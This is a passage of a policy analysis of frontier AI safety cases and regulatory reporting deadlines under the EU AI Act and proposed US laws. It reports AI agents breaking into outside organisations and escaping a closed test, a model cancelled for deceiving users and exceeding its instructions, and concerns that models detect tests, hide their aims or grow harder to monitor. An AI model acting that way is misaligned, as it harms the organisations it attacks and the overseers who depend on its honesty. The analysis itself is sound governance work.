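- The particular processes used to train these models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced it.
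- The company's alignment assessment of the models makes it "unlikely".

Each of these four claims is weaker than the conclusion, so Anthropic can reach "very unlikely" only by combining them. The strength of the combined argument depends on how independent the claims are.

Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model has such a flaw, and that any one of the four lines of evidence would reduce those odds to 1 to 3, or a probability of 25%. These figures are invented. If the four are fully independent, each divides the odds by three:

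1 × (1/3)⁴ = 1/81, or a probability of about 1.2%

If all four share a blind spot, the last three add nothing to the first and the probability stays at 25%. One reviewer could therefore call the flaw very unlikely and another only unlikely, even though both accept all the evidence.

The evidence is probably partly independent, because studying how developers trained a model is different from testing how it behaves. But Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, tests of both old and new models could look too reassuring. Anthropic also acknowledges that models' abilities and inclinations may change suddenly with scale. In that case, experience with earlier models could be a poor guide to new ones.

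Anthropic therefore relies on judgement to decide how closely old models resemble new ones, how much weight to give a good test result and how to combine the four claims. If a model did have this kind of misalignment, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, but Claude is hardly an independent judge of whether models in its own family hide their aims. METR's November review covered automated research, not this claim.

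### The argument over safety cases for AI

Researchers began to propose safety cases for frontier AI in earnest in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues pointed to the method's use in nuclear power and aviation, but acknowledged that there was "still little clarity" about what an AI version would look like. Britain's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases that year. Its staff have since outlined several, including one arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills and another arguing that safeguards would control a model even if it misbehaved.

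As with the goal-setting rules that Cullen proposed for oil platforms, a regulator would not have to write detailed requirements for systems it barely understands. Feakins and colleagues accept this reasoning on the condition that AI developers adopt the methods that made safety cases work elsewhere, which they think developers mostly have not done. Without those methods, they argue, success elsewhere is not a reason to use safety cases for AI.

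Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases start too late. They want the case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. To show that an aircraft engine is safe, engineers can point to decisions throughout its design that made failure less likely, as well as to test results. AI researchers, by contrast, have mostly argued that a finished model is safe to release because testers found nothing wrong with it.

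A developer whose model could help someone build a biological weapon might start by filtering the training data, but it cannot remove every piece of relevant science. It would then train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because refusals sometimes fail, it would also teach the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Finally, it would record the remaining risk and who has accepted it.

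Engineers can predict the effect of a design change much better than AI developers can predict the effect of a change in training, so the comparison with engines is only partly fair. Still, a developer that relies on tests alone has little protection against a model that can detect when it is being tested. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the objection by requiring an analysis of training itself. However, they still separate training from deployment, and Feakins and colleagues oppose dividing a safety case by stage because decisions at one stage affect the next.

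Developers also have to decide which harms to cover. An influential 2024 proposal by Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes that cause "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". A developer using this definition could leave out an accident that killed 100 people, though that is well above California's threshold for a catastrophe.

Extinction raises a different problem. Engineers usually assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity, but if severity is infinite, even a tiny probability makes the risk infinite too. The British "reasonably practicable" standard, which Feakins and colleagues suggest applying, doesn't solve this problem. It weighs cost against risk, and no finite cost is disproportionate to reducing the risk of an infinite harm. Someone still has to decide how much risk of extinction is acceptable, and a developer that decides alone accepts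 that risk for everyone else.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that developers should write safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt argues that writing one has bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that making a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is true of good safety cases, but Greenblatt is worried about what happens when a company with a product to launch writes one. A dissent report reduces that danger more directly than a better diagram of the argument would.

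### How long the analysis takes and how soon it goes out of date

Neither company appears to have published how long its safety analyses take to write. Anthropic's August report covered models the company had on 15 July and was public by 15 August, so Anthropic finished it within about a month of the cut-off date. The company could have started writing earlier, and it had the February report to build on.

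David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches in his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. That is an average of one every three and a half months, though some launches were probably much closer together. After leaving, he wrote in The Atlantic that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He also thought AI companies worked with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear power or aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's account suggests that the launch schedule, rather than the difficulty of the analysis, determined how long he had for each report, though it doesn't establish how long a good report takes.

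Outside review takes longer. METR published its findings 113 days after the cut-off date for the models it assessed, and by then Anthropic had released another model, Opus 5.5. If every review took that long and Anthropic reported every six months, the latest reviewed analysis would be between about four and ten months old. A regulator deciding about a training run this week would have to ask what had changed since that analysis.

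A developer may argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it is unlikely to try. Further training affects some of these arguments sooner than others. It can undermine the argument that the model is unable to cause harm as soon as the model becomes more capable. Safeguards can remain adequate for longer, but only if they can also contain the stronger model. The argument that the model is unlikely to try needs new evidence after any training that might change the model's aims.

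The companies' rules change quickly too. Anthropic introduced version 3.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 29 April and version 3.4 on 8 July. Its August report lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons, which makes its conclusions harder to compare with those in the February report. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It had published the Frontier Governance Framework less than three months earlier.

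For models covered by EU law, OpenAI promises in that framework to update its model report when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. Further training, a new use of the model or a serious incident could all qualify. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. But it will not consider an update necessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception avoids work on a report that OpenAI expects to replace soon, but the planned release may be cancelled. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September after tests found that it deceived users and exceeded its instructions. If OpenAI had skipped an update because it planned to release Astra, the old report would have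 stayed in place with no replacement due.

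## The European Union's model reports and information requests

OpenAI's promise to keep its model reports up to date comes from a European code of practice, which experts wrote to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can demand a developer's full analysis, test the model and require the developer to withdraw it from the European market. The three American states have no comparable powers.

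The developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Its AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026, and in October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. By early December it was reportedly preparing formal proceedings against both companies, but it had not publicly tested or restricted any model.

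### The model report

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are, roughly, those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the main duties of these developers are to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

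Most of the deadlines are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which developers may choose to sign. It first requires a framework that explains how the company manages systemic risk. The company must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the office should have the framework about a week before the release.

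The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. Even a rough forecast could help the AI Office plan its work, although HSE fell behind on offshore safety cases despite knowing how many would arrive and when.

The model report covers a particular model, and the company must normally give it to the AI Office by the model's release in the EU. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, says the report describes the model's characteristics and how the company assessed and reduced the risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says the report also covers outside evaluations and any material changes in the risks. The company must also justify its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. The model report is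 closer to a safety case than any other document that governments receive under AI laws.

If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days after the release. In that case, it must send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for accepting the risk. The AI Office therefore receives the claim and the argument first but may wait three weeks for much of the evidence, while customers are already using the model.

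Even a report sent on time can leave the AI Office no time to object before the release. The Code sets no waiting period, and the company does not need the office's approval, so it can send its report and release the model on the same day.

After the release, the company must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with the exceptions that OpenAI copied into its own framework. Between full assessments, Samwald and colleagues expect signatories to run simpler tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Signatories must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests the risks are no longer acceptable.

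### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code's deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the type of harm and run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| Type of harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of a model's weights | Within 5 days |
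| Death of a person | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

According to ALLAI's account of the two-day deadline, a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Infrastructure failures have the earliest deadline, probably because they may still be spreading when the report is due, while connecting a death with a model may take longer.

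The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns to reduce risks from AI. Its reporting must cover the chain of events, the root cause and the corrective actions. Under the American laws, a state could wait indefinitely for this explanation. In Europe, a company could still delay the final report by not declaring the incident resolved, but it would have to keep sending updates.

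The five-day deadline is the most relevant to the 2026 incidents. If Australia's Medicare portal had been in Europe and the AI Office had considered the intrusion a serious breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 17 August, because OpenAI had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. That is 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, so the portal's operator would have depended on the office to warn it.

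OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before announcing them, according to officials cited in The Indian Express. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after discovering it, so it notified the Commission well within five days. The companies took longer to recognise incidents than to report them, and the Code addresses this delay only indirectly. Samwald and colleagues warn that important records may be lost or overwritten before a company notices an incident, so signatories must keep track of relevant information in advance.

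### Developers that have not signed the Code

The experts who led the drafting call the Code a "voluntary tool", according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. Those that have not signed still have the Act's four duties and must show in another way that they comply. They must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

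A developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed date for a model report. It must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Act sets no number of days for these models. The AI Office could use the Code's deadlines as a benchmark, though it would have to show that a slower developer had broken the Act, not just the Code.

The developer might also dispute what it has to report. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The definition has no separate category for cyberattacks, so a developer that has not signed the Code could argue that it need not report an intrusion that did no serious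 damage. Signatories have agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

In return, signatories get some legal certainty. The Code states, however, that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. CSET therefore overstates the protection when it says that regulators will presume a company complies if it follows the Code. The Commission could still fine a signatory, though it must take the signatory's commitments under the Code into account when setting the amount.

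### Requests, evaluations and restrictions

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for the documents that the Act requires and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it seeks and set a deadline. It must also warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

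Like HSE's power to demand information, Article 91 sets no minimum or maximum time for a company to respond. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), procedural rules that took effect on 10 August, gives only general guidance. When the Commission sets a deadline, it must consider both the company's right to be heard and the need for an efficient investigation. It may grant an extension if the company asks in time and gives good reasons, but must consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

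Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model either because the developer's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand source code, model weights and access to the computers that host the model. It can ask for all the access that the developer's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. Unlike the NRC at Davis-Besse, the AI Office can examine the system while it keeps running.

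Under *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine. The developer may instead offer its own commitments during talks, which the Commission can then make binding.

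In an emergency, the Commission's procedural rules allow it to impose interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the developer appears to have broken the Act. The second condition makes this power narrower than HSE's power to issue a prohibition notice, which does not depend on a breach.

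It is also unclear whether the emergency power would survive a court challenge. The Act requires the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines. A developer could argue that a new power to keep models off the market exceeds that mandate. The Commission could reply that a fine years later would not remedy an urgent danger, but that is a stronger reason to give the Commission the power than evidence that the Act already does.

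*Article 101* lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading information, refuses access to a model or fails to take a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine of 3% of a year's turnover equals about 11 days of sales, whereas California's maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's sales for any large developer. But the EU cap is based on the previous year's turnover, so it deters a fast-growing company less. If sales have tripled since then, the maximum fine equals less than four days of current sales. A developer that expects to lose weeks of sales by delaying a release might still prefer the fine, though it could not be sure of keeping the model on the market.

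Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It must impose the fine within five years of the end of the conduct being penalized. Each request for information restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten, not counting time spent in court. These periods suit a penalty for past conduct but would be far too long for deciding whether a model is safe to use now.

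### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU. Another legal analysis, on Mondaq, gives the date as 29 August, which is too late for most of the requests. A Commission spokesman had confirmed them by 26 August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

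The later date may come from a post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She posted it on the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, but it is unclear how many had to answer questions about safety. Borak and AFP report that the requests to the whole group covered both safety and copyright. According to Mondaq, however, the 30 or more companies received questions about copyright because they had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. Separate questions about safety went to an undisclosed number of developers, including some of the most advanced, Mondaq reports.

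Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, describes the safety questions. The Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor models after release. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' recommendations. The last question is useful because a developer can commission a thorough outside review and then ignore it.

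Virkkunen said the Commission had not questioned every developer because it had already been in close contact with some of them. This fits the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which calls informal dialogue the "first tool of choice". Dialogue can be quicker than a formal request, and a company may speak more freely. But a formal request puts the company's answers on record, and the company clearly risks fines if they are misleading. FirstEnergy's sworn answers were false, but the government could later penalise the company for them because it had given them formally.

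The title of the August letters, "Simple request for information", caused some confusion about whether companies had to reply. A developer that received one about its model did have to. Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply" the information, with no exception for simple requests, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a product such as a chatbot, because a separate part of the Act covers those requests.

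Each letter had to contain a deadline, but neither the Commission nor the companies appear to have published any of them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the AI Office allowed a week or three months, whether it asked for the most urgent answers first, or whether anyone replied late.

### The questions about the 2026 incidents

According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October for information about the summer's breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

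These questions would help a regulator decide whether further training was safe, but they came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to restart. The company resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, the earliest day the Commission could have sent an October request. The Commission had known about the incidents since July and might have learned something from its informal contacts in the meantime, but there is no public account of it asking OpenAI to wait.

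By 4 December both companies had replied, and a spokesperson said the Commission was assessing the answers. The replies therefore took nine weeks or less, but the deadlines are not public. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December but might wait until January. The spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information.

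Opening proceedings would start the process that can lead to a fine, but it would not by itself restrict a model or stop a training run. The Commission can use its other powers without first opening proceedings, so it could demand access to a model while it decides whether to open them. A delay until January would therefore matter less for safety than a decision not to evaluate the models.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, so the companies might argue that it does not apply to the tests. The exemption could protect OpenAI from much of the case, because the company never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

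The Commission could argue that the exemption does not apply, because it does not cover testing "in real world conditions" and the agents reached real companies. OpenAI could answer that it had planned a closed test and that the agents' escape did not change that. The Commission would have a better argument if the model tested were already on the European market, because the exemption covers only work done before that point. Samwald and colleagues also expect signatories to manage risks during development, but that duty is hard to apply to a model that the developer never plans to sell.

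The companies could also object to fines for conduct that ended before 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Hugging Face breach happened in July, when the companies' duties had applied for almost a year but no one could yet impose fines for violating them. This objection would not apply to a fine for a misleading answer to an October request.

### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

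Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. At the end of July, the Commission announced another 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

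If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 people. The policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The AI Office's smaller staff is less of a handicap because it has far fewer developers to supervise than HSE had oil platforms. But the platforms changed slowly, while an AI developer may release a new model before the office has finished studying the last one.

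The office can also call on outside experts. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. When the Commission appoints experts to evaluate a model, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in the past 12 months. This protects their independence, but it may exclude some of the people who know the developer's models best.

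Until August the Commission depended on developers to offer access. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office official had complained in March that larger developers were hesitant to share information. In May OpenAI volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no agreement on its Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

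The Commission can now compel developers to give it access. It does not appear to have done so in response to the summer's incidents, since its spokesperson said in December that it had "only" sent requests for information. Until it tests a model or examines internal records, it has to judge the companies largely by what they tell it.

Testing the model would not answer every question either. In the months before the Hugging Face breach, some OpenAI staff saw warning signs that did not reach the people in charge. An evaluator could test the model without learning this, because the failure was in how the company handled information. To find such a failure, the AI Office would need messages, logs and staff interviews.

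The AI Office can request the messages and logs under Article 91 if it knows what to ask for. Its power to interview staff is less certain. McNeil reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations, but Mondaq places the powers to interview staff and inspect premises in the rules for AI systems, and the articles on models mention neither power. The AI Office might be able to use these powers by investigating a product built on the model, but that would not help with a research model that has no product.

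A new whistleblower tool could partly fill the gap, because employees can use it to report possible violations confidentially and might tell the office which records to request. But the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse were regularly on site and could notice things that nobody had thought to report.

### Objections from industry, Washington and campaigners

Technology companies objected to the procedural rules before the Commission adopted them. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, told the Commission in April that its draft needed "significant improvements". Mätzler, writing from the developers' side, says the AI Office was very cooperative before August but that its first requests were not as simple as their title suggested.

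The burden of answering is a weak objection when the AI Office asks for documents that developers should have had since August 2025. Security is a more serious concern. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and, where necessary to protect its evaluation, require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning which tests to prepare for. But the logs may also help detect theft, and in August the Commission was asking developers how they prevent it.

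The procedural rules partly address this concern by requiring outside experts to follow security protocols. The Commission must also protect trade secrets and ask only for data that is strictly necessary. It could reduce the danger further by testing models on the developer's own computers, so the weights never leave them.

President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could increase the tension. The first requests also went to companies in Europe and Asia, which counts against the accusation. But any proceedings over the summer's breaches would begin with two American companies. Both admitted that their models had broken into other organisations, which gives the Commission an obvious reason to choose them. The choice would still be easier to defend if the Commission showed that it would treat a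 European or Chinese developer the same way.

Proceedings could also discourage disclosure. Australia plans to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties. The Code says reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not guarantee a smaller penalty. The Commission could still reduce fines in practice, because it must consider the nature and gravity of an infringement when setting them.

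In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the rules in full. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawal from the market. They also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU must be able to verify claims about, for example, computing use and test results.

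The letter is right about verification, but the AI Office does not have to try every milder step before taking a stronger one. If a reply suggested an urgent danger, the Office could demand access to the model immediately. A fine or withdrawal would be disproportionate if the reply revealed only a missing document. The public cannot judge which response the incidents deserve, because the Commission has published neither the companies' replies nor its assessment of them.

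## Proposals for disclosure schedules for frontier AI

No US federal law requires AI developers to submit a safety analysis. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary review of the most capable new models. Members of Congress, AI companies and advocacy groups have proposed compulsory disclosure schedules, but senators left for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive package, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

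The proposals differ most in which event triggers the disclosure deadlines. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, most of them ran on a research model that the company never planned to release. Under a schedule that starts with a release, the government would have learned nothing about that attack, however short the deadlines.

### Training runs and releases

Planning a training run triggers almost no deadlines in the federal proposals. The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If it has also spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years and earned more than $50 million,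 it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The deadline is 90 days after it first qualifies or a year after the Act passes, whichever is later.

The bill's revenue threshold is much lower than the $500 million a year in the state laws, so the bill would cover a well-funded developer with few customers. But the framework is a general policy, and the developer would not have to send anyone an analysis of a particular training run before starting it.

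*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would also cover a company once it starts training a model of that size, provided it has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company's framework would have to state the conditions under which it would stop development. Government examiners would test models at "critical times" in development, which might include the start of training, but ARI does not set dates. OpenAI's September guidelines go further by requiring safety documentation for a reinforcement learning run, though auditors might be the only people outside the company who read it.

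Releases get much more attention. Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. The National Security Agency would use a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualify. A developer could then give the government access to a qualifying model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government would choose together.

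Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered one day would still comply with the order. The order also does not call for a safety case. Officials get the model and have to test it themselves, which protects them from a misleading analysis by the developer but leaves them without the developer's knowledge of how the model was built.

On 21 May, Trump had been ready to sign a version of the executive order with a 90-day window. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026), he cancelled the ceremony after calls from Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks. Industry executives had wanted a window closer to two weeks.

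Officials finished the framework on time, by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the leading companies had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or even admit that one took place.

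The order rules out compulsory licensing, so it gives officials no new power to block a model during the review. But they had other means, and in June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. ARI complains that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, a company might find it risky to refuse a formally voluntary review.

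On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI urged the government to go further and require testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's most important requirements rely on test methods and documents that "do not yet exist". It said the plan presents its duties as a list, although they form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. HSE's backlog of offshore safety cases supports this objection.

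The FRONTIER Act would require less before a release. A developer would publish a report on the model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments "before or when" it deploys the model. As in California, officials might therefore first see the report on launch day. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed on 7 October that independent auditors confirm before release that the developer meets federal safeguards. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models.

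### Calendar dates and material changes

ARI proposes requiring developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research. It gives three reasons: automated research could speed up every other danger, human oversight weakens as automation grows, and the government needs evidence on whether AI systems that improve AI will cause runaway progress or stall. Companies now hold most of that evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

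The filings would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Developers would also report how much of that work people review. For example, if agents made 50,000 changes to a company's code in a quarter and staff examined 1,000, the company would report a review rate of 2%. Because someone who approves hundreds of changes an hour is not really checking them, the company would also have to show that reviewers had enough time and information to judge the work.

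The regulator would receive these filings in confidence. The public would get summaries only on safety, evaluation and oversight, plus the government's periodic reports on the industry as a whole. A worrying filing could lead to an examination or to more frequent reporting, but would not by itself stop any work.

If automation changes materially between quarters, the developer would have to report it within four business days. ARI borrowed this arrangement from American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and report major events separately. In the text of ARI's blueprint, the four days run from the discovery of the change, but in a table they run from the change itself.

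The choice of starting point could change the deadline considerably. Suppose that agents take over a research task on Monday 3 August and managers recognise the significance on Friday 14 August. If the deadline is counted from discovery, the report is due on 20 August. If it is counted from the event, the report is due on 7 August, a week before anyone knew there was something to report. Discovery is the fairer starting point, but it gives companies a reason not to look. A law could limit that problem by counting from when the company should reasonably have known, much as New York and Illinois do for incidents.

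The FRONTIER Act sets longer intervals than the quarterly filings in ARI's proposal. Large developers would review their frameworks and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. A developer that materially changed its framework would have 30 days to publish its justification. The bill's scheduled duties mostly concern a company's rules and whether it follows them, while ARI's filings would cover what the company's systems are doing.

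### Incidents and requests

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The bill defines these incidents more broadly than the state laws do, because theft of a model's weights or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives no deadline for these reports. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, gives a deadline of 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft.

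ARI would require "prompt" reports without setting a deadline in hours, though each framework would have to specify when the developer notifies the authorities. Anthropic's draft bill would also require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, according to Business Today, citing Politico. A separate U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would let a cabinet secretary decide which models and developers are dangerous enough to cover.

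Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both contain another 72-hour deadline, under which outside evaluators that find an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department. This deadline could start without any incident, but it starts only when the evaluator reaches a conclusion, so an evaluator could spend two months deciding and still report on time.

Evaluators would also make most of the requests. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records "at any time". Cantwell would require developers to give auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents. ARI would give this work to government teams modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks.

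An examiner who already has access to a company's records does not need to send a letter and wait 30 days for the company to describe them. Examiners would also need specialists to interpret what they find, because even on-site inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant missed the meaning of what they saw. Still, giving examiners access reduces the regulator's dependence on the response window more than any change to the window's length could.

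### Who could stop a model

The three main proposals would all let the government intervene in an emergency, but they differ on who decides and whether the model keeps running in the meantime.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The secretary would have to state the reasons for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

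ARI would let senior officials order an immediate halt to development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. To get the extension, the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence. Commerce officials who believed that a model posed an imminent danger would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend it. The draft would also bar every other federal agency from halting a model on its own authority.

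In June, Anthropic had asked Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous deployments, Quartz reports. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the bill represents that framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. However, the June framework also covered the danger from AI that speeds up AI development, the subject on which ARI wants the most frequent reports. According to Politico, the bill would let the government act only on cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape control.

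Under both Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, the danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or about $1 billion in damage. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. British inspectors can already do something similar with an improvement notice.

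Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that ignored an emergency order could owe $10 million a day for each violation, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A company that barely qualifies for the bill's top tier takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the fine would exceed its daily revenue. The largest developers earn far more, but the penalty grows every day, unlike the fixed maximums in the state laws.

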